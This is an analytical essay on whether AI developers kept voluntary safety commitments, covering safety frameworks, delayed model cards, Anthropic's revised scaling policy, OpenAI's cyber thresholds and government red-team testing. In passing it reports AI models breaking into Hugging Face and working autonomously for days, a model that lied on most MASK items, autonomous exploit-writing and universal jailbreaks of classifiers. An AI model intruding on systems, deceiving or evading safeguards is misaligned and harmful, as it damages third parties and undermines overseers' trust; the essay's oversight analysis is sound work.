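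The differences between groups of signatories don't show that signing had an effect. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and the eight that signed that September averaged 45, but the July group included nearly all the leading developers, which already had safety researchers, published papers and customers who asked about risk. Six of the seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they took the top six places with an average of 74 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, the same as Adobe and Stability AI in the September group. This suggests that being a leading developer mattered more than signing early, though one company is thin evidence.

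This selection could also hide an effect of the commitments. If the leaders were already doing most of what they promised, the commitments could change little at those companies. A company such as Cohere or Nvidia might have scored lower and still changed more. Apple's score is also hard to interpret, because the company signed in July 2024 and had only five months to act before the cut-off at the end of the year.

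Without scores from before July 2023, nobody can say how much of the 53 percent the companies would have scored anyway. The researchers' automated search covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so work done months before the commitments could count towards them. That makes 53 percent far too high as an estimate of what the promises achieved. The lack of scores for companies that never signed could push an estimate up if the signatories were already more careful, or down if the other companies copied them.

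The Frontier Model Forum is one of the likelier cases of a promise changing what developers did. The signatories promised to establish or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and four of them founded this one in the same month. But setting up an industry body requires little of the companies, and they may have planned it before they made the promise.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because signatories promised to publish a specific document, a safety framework, by the summit in France that opened on 10 February 2025. About a month later, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks among the twenty signatories (the original sixteen and four that joined later). Two others had published narrower documents: IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung covered only AI that runs on its devices.

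| By METR's count | Original sixteen | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 10 | 2 |
| Published something narrower | 2 | 0 |
| Published nothing | 4 | 2 |

The ten include xAI, which had published only a draft. Hardly any companies caught up later. An update of METR's comparison still counted the same twelve. The four original signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral and Inflection, are smaller organisations, and three are outside the United States. They may have had fewer staff for the work, or less reason to fear embarrassment in Washington and London.

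The Seoul commitments probably did change what some companies did. METR's comparison of frameworks covered three developers in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025. The file name of Amazon's framework ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which looks like a last revision the day before the Paris summit, the deadline for publishing. Cohere's and xAI's file names also include dates in February 2025. These three companies have little in common, so without the deadline it is hard to explain why they would all finish the same kind of document in the same month. A few companies would no doubt have published a framework eventually, because customers or legislators would have asked for one.

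Publishing a framework was only part of the promise. The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. The Midas Project is a watchdog and grades strictly. Its ten failures include Meta, which METR counts as having a framework, because it checked for everything the company had signed up to and METR checked only whether a document existed. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that the commitments in the frameworks are often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them.

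xAI's draft shows how little formal compliance can require. According to the draft, its thresholds, metrics and procedures "could be used" to manage risk, and xAI "intend[ed]" to use certain benchmarks. Of the nine elements that METR looks for, the draft had five, including capability thresholds and security for the weights. It contained no conditions for halting development or deployment, and no arrangements for oversight. The draft therefore left out the part of the Seoul promise most likely to cost xAI money, which was to hold back a model that it could not make safe enough.

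xAI gave itself until 10 May 2025 to publish a final version and missed that deadline too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July the company released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, although at Seoul it had also promised to be open about its risk assessments, according to Fortune (2025). None of this carried a penalty. In a version of the framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's SB 53, two days before that law made a published framework a legal duty.

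### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over a broken promise involves Google, which usually scores well. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google described the model as ahead of its rivals by "meaningful margins". On 3 April a Google product director told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish the card with the full launch. But Google had already offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

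Fortune (2025) wrote in April that the missing card broke promises Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with results from specific tests, which found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers in that update without naming them.

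In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The activist group PauseAI organised the letter. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the governments and outside groups that test each model.

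Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks" by AISI and others. It told TIME that three other outside groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had also received the model. It also said AISI had received the model only after its public release.

Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise we mean. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google says it did. No public evidence contradicts this, though nobody outside the company could check it in March. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of that promise. PauseAI has a stronger case that Google broke its promise to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in testing. Google did not answer Fortune's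 questions about this in April, and gave its explanation in August, after the parliamentarians had written their letter. The Seoul text sets no deadline, so Google could say it complied. But an explanation five months after the release is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

The case also shows a weakness in scoring companies on a single date, because a company that passes can break the same promise with its next model. Wang and colleagues credited Google with publishing safety evaluations as of December 2024, but three months later Google released a more capable model without publishing one.

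OpenAI and Meta did similar things that year. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. Google's excuse depended on the meaning of "deployment" and OpenAI's on the meaning of "frontier", terms that their promises had left them free to interpret.

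Critics can use a promise to press a company even when the company interprets it in its own favor. Google published its fuller report 19 days after Fortune's article, but it had said that a report would come eventually, so the criticism may have affected only the timing. The promises at least gave journalists and parliamentarians a text to hold Google to.

### Has disclosure risen or fallen?

Most checks of the promises cover a single point in time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, comes closer to tracking the same behaviour over time. It scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the source of their training data, the computing power they used or the results of risk tests. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman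 and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

Much of the rise came from a change of method. The researchers searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but asked companies to submit reports for the second. Companies scored in both years released previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. Disclosure did increase, but this seems to be because Stanford asked for it rather than because of the White House commitments, which were already in force when the first edition appeared.

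The fall is harder to interpret because the index changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new topics and made several old criteria stricter, so a company that disclosed exactly the same things could lose points. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four did badly. The other nine companies averaged about 49 in 2025, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the apparent decline. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74 to 30 percent, but the researchers had approached a different set of companies. All nine companies scored in both years submitted reports in 2024, and all but Anthropic and Mistral did so in 2025.

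Some of the decline is still real. Seven of those nine companies scored lower than in 2024. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, which harder indicators could easily explain. OpenAI lost 14 points and Mistral 37, and Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI. Losses that large are unlikely to come from the new indicators alone, because IBM rose to 95, the highest score in the index's history, under the same rules. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

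The 2025 scores also allow a crude comparison with non-signatories, which the White House study lacks. The six companies that had signed the White House commitments averaged about 48, and the other seven averaged about 35. But without IBM, the signatories' average drops to about 38, and two small companies that never signed, AI21 Labs and Writer, scored far higher than the signatories OpenAI, Google and Meta. The three most transparent companies all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customers who want documentation influence companies more than a promise to a government does.

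The index is an imperfect test of the promises because it covers much that the companies never promised the White House, such as information about training data or energy use. They did promise to report on capabilities and safety, and they tend to disclose more in those areas. But Wan and colleagues found that companies often described their test methods in too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. Five leading developers, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little reason to earn a high one.

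Overall, developers therefore disclosed a little more in 2025 than just after the first promises, as measured by a somewhat harder test, but several of the largest signatories had become more secretive since 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades safety practices more broadly, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Mistral came last. The institute's reviewers were more troubled by changes to the promises themselves. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if a model became too dangerous.

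## Do company safety frameworks hold when they are costly?

A safety framework requires little of a company until one of its models reaches a capability threshold. The company may then have to pay for stronger safeguards, release the model late or stop work on it. Several companies have now faced such decisions, and what they did depended largely on how much they would have to give up. They accepted safeguards that took engineering time and annoyed some customers. OpenAI accepted weeks of delay in August 2026, shortly after its agents had broken into other companies' systems. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop development before having to keep it.

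### From a threat to a decision

A framework is a series of if-then rules. The company describes a threat, such as a novice using a model to make a known biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model would make that threat much more serious. METR quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it can give meaningful help to someone with basic relevant training, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide.

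Next, the company tests the model. In the cheaper tests, the model answers questions about biology and laboratory work. In an uplift trial, which is slower and more expensive, researchers compare the results of people who attempt a task with the model and people who attempt it without. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must hold it back until the company has put the required safeguards in place and satisfied itself that they work.

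OpenAI also has a higher threshold, "Critical", for capabilities that create a new kind of threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company or if stolen. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who oversees the policy.

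The company chooses the threats, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the safeguards, so how much a framework limits its choices depends on how precisely it has written the rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al.) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Low scores are unsurprising, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most of them could do much better without inventing new practices.

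The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates the leading companies slightly more favourably. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. For their frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, and none of the other five got higher than a D. The reviewers thought that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement, and they found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

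These grades mostly measure the written frameworks. A company might act cautiously despite having a vague framework, or rewrite a detailed one, so its actual decisions are better evidence.

### Safeguards against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's tests had suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons. The company was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but it could no longer make a good case that the model was below it, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

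The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the work this required across the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partners selling the models on other platforms ran the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse in this way without something very much like the policy.

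This is unusually direct evidence of an effect, because an insider is saying what would have happened otherwise. Karnofsky helped to invent these policies and has an interest in their success. But he was explaining why Anthropic should drop a central part of the policy, and he isn't sure the classifiers were worth the effort. He also thinks the results for security were mixed. Anthropic worked hard on limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal, and he worries that this led it to neglect more ordinary security.

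Anthropic (2026) describes the cost of ASL-3 to the company as "reasonable", so the framework seems to have changed Anthropic's conduct at moderate cost. It is less clear whether the framework reduced risk. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high.

OpenAI made a similar decision about biology. As its models approached the High threshold in June 2025, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. It has since treated its recent models, including the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as High in biology, according to that model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*. This fits the framework, but it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's case. OpenAI mentions no delayed release in its summary of the episode, and there is no account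 like Karnofsky's of what the company would otherwise have done.

### Two models that were good at hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. According to the Future of Life Institute's report, the company was worried because Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some in virtually every major operating system and browser. It could also write working programs to exploit them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. By restricting the model, Anthropic gave up sales of its most capable product to most customers.

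Anthropic's framework does not appear to have required this. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by an AI system, one for the automation of research, and none for hacking. The policy included a promise to delay a model, but only if Anthropic was clearly ahead of its competitors and the model could compress two years of AI progress into one. A new version took effect on 2 April with the same list of sections.

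Even the older, stricter policy had no formal threshold for hacking. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy listed cyber operations only as a capability under "active assessment". The February revision removed that reference.

Anthropic therefore seems to have restricted the model by choice, and it had good reasons to do so without any policy. Years of running tests and managing safeguards under the framework may have made the choice easier, though no public evidence shows this. The case reflects well on Anthropic's judgement but is weak evidence that frameworks bind companies. It also shows how a framework can miss a danger. Anthropic had spent two and a half years preparing mainly for biological weapons, but the first model it withheld from the public was dangerous for another reason. In June it released Fable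 5, a successor with safeguards.

OpenAI's framework rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards. Several experts thought OpenAI's models reached this level in July, when they broke into Hugging Face (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

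Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project said a plain reading of the framework supported this, although he accepted that the phrase about severity left room for argument. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It had rated one, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and later deactivated the other, an unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026).

The framework had a clearer effect on OpenAI's next model, Astra, which played no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until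 it had the right safeguards.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported that these steps had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI had also begun to monitor its models much more closely during training, which added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. Its largest planned training run did not resume until 28 August.

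On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards were now good enough for release, but that it would at first give only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The framework may not explain all of this. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks because of the break-in at Hugging Face. The framework probably had more influence on the restrictions on Astra, because they followed within a day of a specific finding and matched a specific rule. But a company whose models had just attacked another business would have wanted better security anyway.

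OpenAI also didn't halt all work on Astra. The wording Nolan quoted requires development to stop only until OpenAI has specified suitable standards, so the company could write the standards and then continue any work that met them. This is a much smaller sacrifice than "halt" suggests, though it could still improve safety if the standards are good.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework because its models are reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company says the current document is too narrow for what is coming. Critics have reason to read the new version closely, because an earlier revision left OpenAI the option of releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Before that revision, OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

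### Three disputed releases

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company lacked definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold, and again acted as a precaution. Under its framework, a High rating in cybersecurity can require protections against misalignment when the company uses the model heavily in its own research. These protections are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions.

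In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, as Gallagher points out. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said that the safeguards applied only when a model had strong hacking skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

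OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text, but the company said that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If so, a model could have that ability without triggering the rule. By contrast, when OpenAI was uncertain about the model's hacking skills, it assumed the worst. Johnson raised the dispute again after the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models had reportedly worked on their own for days. He asked where the safeguards were now that the missing condition was plainly met.

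On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. It published no new risk evaluation with the update. Google's framework calls for new risk tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

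A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluation applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on the newer model. That would explain the jump in scores, but it is unconfirmed. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have followed its rule on testing without disclosing the results. Waiting a week for the model card would have done Google little harm, so the case is better evidence of carelessness about the framework than of commercial pressure.

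xAI had written the most precise rule of the three. Under the version of its framework published in August 2025, it could not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes when someone puts pressure on it. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent, since it can act as well as talk.

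A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under xAI's limit of 50 percent. Perhaps xAI made the model more honest to meet the limit, which would be a small effect of the framework. It may instead have trained the model to do well on this particular test, or just been lucky. In any case, the limit was generous, because a company could meet it and still release a model that lied on nearly half the questions.

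### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. It had described the previous version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves most of the demanding rules into the second category.

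Williams and Freund compared the two versions in detail. The main changes were as follows.

| Subject | Previous policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause training and release | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Theft of weights by states | Protection required for future, more capable models | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
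| Automated AI research | First threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at two years of AI progress in one |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Covered |
| Reports on overall risk | Not required at regular intervals | Required every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It also promised to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. The new risk reports are more substantial than the usual documents about individual models. In them, Anthropic must cover some models that it uses only internally and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also say if it is going ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

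Anthropic may still have to delay in two situations. If it is about to build a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must first make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them before it proceeds. It does not have to delay in the most likely situation, where several companies are at a similar level and at least one lacks strong safeguards.

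The old policy was also conditional, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if others did not keep up, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

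Besides pointing to competitors, Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic makes the same argument in its policy. It says that if one careful company pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives a different main reason. He says the old policy was distorting the company's work. The policy's higher thresholds implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from theft by governments, and the company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that a model would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with much the same effect. He did not think a pause by Anthropic alone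 would be wise.

The pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, described earlier, came from this situation. Karnofsky felt a similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. Unclear test results made both pressures harder to resist. Anthropic had expected its tests to show fairly clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where it can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. With ASL-3, the company could err on the side of caution without too great a burden, but at the next level caution might have meant stopping.

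Karnofsky may be right that Anthropic's judgements stayed reasonable, but people under pressure to reach a conclusion often don't notice that the pressure has influenced them. His solution is to remove the automatic pause, which makes it easier to judge honestly whether a model has crossed the threshold. Another solution would have been to keep the pause and let outsiders make that judgement. That would have dealt with the conflict of interest, but not with his objection that it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone.

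Some of the strongest criticism came from people who had believed Anthropic would keep to its old policy. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong said that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus among the Sirens. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected large changes and that his earlier writing had mentioned escape clauses. He accepted that the complaints were probably partly true, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. In his post, he also acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

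In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Many of them now expect it to make some effort on safety but not to let safety interfere much with its business plans. Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, but came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest about a promise it was unlikely to keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

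Anthropic's official policy describes the race as a collective action problem, much like the prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky disagrees, because he thinks some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors will rarely take effect, because at least one competitor will usually not be careful.

### Was the old policy ever binding?

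Critics can argue that the old policy was empty because Anthropic could change it at will, and did so before it led to a pause. Karnofsky himself does not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the commitment to pause, which outsiders valued most, would not have worked.

But Anthropic would have had little reason to revise a policy that had no effect. Karnofsky pushed for this revision for about a year, and wanted it urgently because the old rules were affecting decisions every day. Staff worried about crossing the thresholds because they expected it to hurt the company, which would have to either pause or openly break its word. The ASL-3 safeguards are also hard to explain if nobody at Anthropic took the policy seriously.

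Both views can be right if breaking a commitment costs a company money. Suppose, with invented figures, that abandoning a published commitment would cost a company $500 million in lost trust, staff and customers. The company will keep a commitment that costs $100 million, even if it would rather not. It will rewrite one that costs $5 billion, preferably well before it has to pay. The commitment holds only while keeping it costs less than breaking it. Hermle and Leicht were right that companies would not keep their frameworks under a serious threat to the business, but wrong if they meant that companies would drop them at the first inconvenience.

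Karnofsky's account of why the old policy influenced the company supports this. He thinks it did so mostly because everyone there knew that the leaders had publicly committed to a goal, so anyone who got in the way met resistance. He thinks fear of a forced pause mattered less. The new roadmap relies on the same kind of pressure, and he hopes it will work better because the goals are achievable. Anthropic has promised to publish whether it meets them, so we can eventually check. But Anthropic also chooses the goals, so a good record could mean only that they were easy.

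When a company rewrites a safety promise, the recruits, customers and legislators who relied on the old policy probably have less reason to rely on the new one. If other companies conclude that the revision did little damage to the company's reputation, they will have less to deter them from breaking their own promises.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Nobody outside the companies could settle these disputes at the time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy partly changes that. A third party will check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic must review a risk report in full, but only if it covers a model that could greatly speed up research and the public version leaves out important information. They then have about 30 days to comment publicly. When the policy came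 out, none of Anthropic's models was capable enough to require such a review.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

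OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work on the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and the rules for settling disputes and avoiding conflicts of interest. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

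A delay of a few weeks would do little harm to a report on general practices, but it could make a warning about an imminent release useless. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates how secure these evaluators' access is, because they are there at the companies' invitation, while a bank cannot send its examiners away.

Their access could still have helped in some of the disputed cases. An evaluator inside Google in February 2026 could have found out which model Deep Think was using, and one inside OpenAI could have looked for evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex worked independently for long periods. Access would have made less difference at xAI, where the rule and the score were already public and the company released the model anyway. Both arrangements are only weeks old, and they will be much easier to judge once an evaluator reaches a conclusion that would require the company to give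 up a release.

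## Does government testing change models and releases?

Government testers depend on access that a developer can refuse, as do the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The government testers have found weaknesses in both companies' safeguards, which the companies then repaired, once within one business day. But there is no documented case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of what government testers found under an access agreement.

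### What a testing agreement provides

The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for access to new models and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, NIST said that the agreements supported testing in classified settings and that evaluators from across government could take part. NIST did not specify in either the 2024 or the 2026 announcement how long before a release a developer must hand over a model.

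Developers can give government testers extensive access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave CAISI and AISI early versions of its safeguards, unprotected models, design documents and a record of known weaknesses. Testers could also see how its classifiers scored each attempted attack. OpenAI gave AISI similar access and switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. Early access to safeguards gives developers time to fix flaws before the public can exploit them.

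If CAISI concluded that a model was too dangerous and the developer disagreed, the agreements, as NIST describes them, would give officials no way to stop the launch. Officials would need some other legal power, such as the export controls they used against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

CAISI has announced agreements with five developers, which do not include Meta, Amazon, Mistral or any Chinese company. CAISI can still examine other developers' models if anyone can download the weights, but only after release, when the developer can no longer recall the copies. It has published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd. In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI received recent core models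 from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports.

### What testers found in 2025

The best evidence that testing changes models comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025.

| Developer and testers | Weaknesses found | Developer's response | Time to repair |
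|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with CAISI | Two, in ChatGPT Agent | Fixed both | One business day |
| OpenAI with AISI | More than a dozen reports on safeguards against biological misuse | Changed the product, its enforcement of rules and its classifiers | Not given |
| Anthropic with both | Five kinds, no total given | Patched some, redesigned safeguards after one | Not given |

ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI studied the product before its launch in July, then attacked the released version and found two flaws. These could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then built an attack that worked about half the time.

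AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May to August 2025 its testers attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI says "some" of AISI's reports led to each kind of fix, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI addressed every report.

At Anthropic, testers found weaknesses in the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic made its most substantial repair after the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests. It restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of just blocking that method. This probably improved security more than a patch would have, because attackers can often get around a patch by varying the method slightly.

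Both companies had an interest in describing the work as a success, and they chose which findings to publish. The institutes' own accounts add little. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long, gives no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the same two posts for details. The institutes evidently accept the companies' accounts, but they have published nothing that would let an outsider check those accounts.

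Even so, the ChatGPT Agent case is fairly convincing. OpenAI had already launched the product, so its own tests had missed the flaws, and it fixed them within a day of receiving a specific report from CAISI. Another researcher or a criminal might have found the flaws eventually, so CAISI's contribution was to get them fixed sooner.

The effect of AISI's work on biological safeguards is harder to isolate. OpenAI ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on these safeguards, which might have found some of the same problems. AISI's testers had inside information and were exempt from account bans, so some of the flaws they found would have been hard for real attackers to find. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. By then, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before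 they finished. AISI's own post doesn't include this assessment, but if it is right, the work reduced the risk of misuse as well as changing what OpenAI did.

### Repairs are cheaper than delays

Postponing a launch usually costs a developer far more than fixing a classifier, so a developer might welcome testers who find flaws but refuse to let the testing affect its schedule. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while AISI's testing was under way, and described the work as continuous rather than tied to any one launch. Government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's systems before and after release. Neither company mentions changing a release date.

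The government had Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, but this involved a legal order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages a few weeks later, soon enough that the order may have influenced its decision. Neither case therefore shows what a testing agreement can achieve without a legal order.

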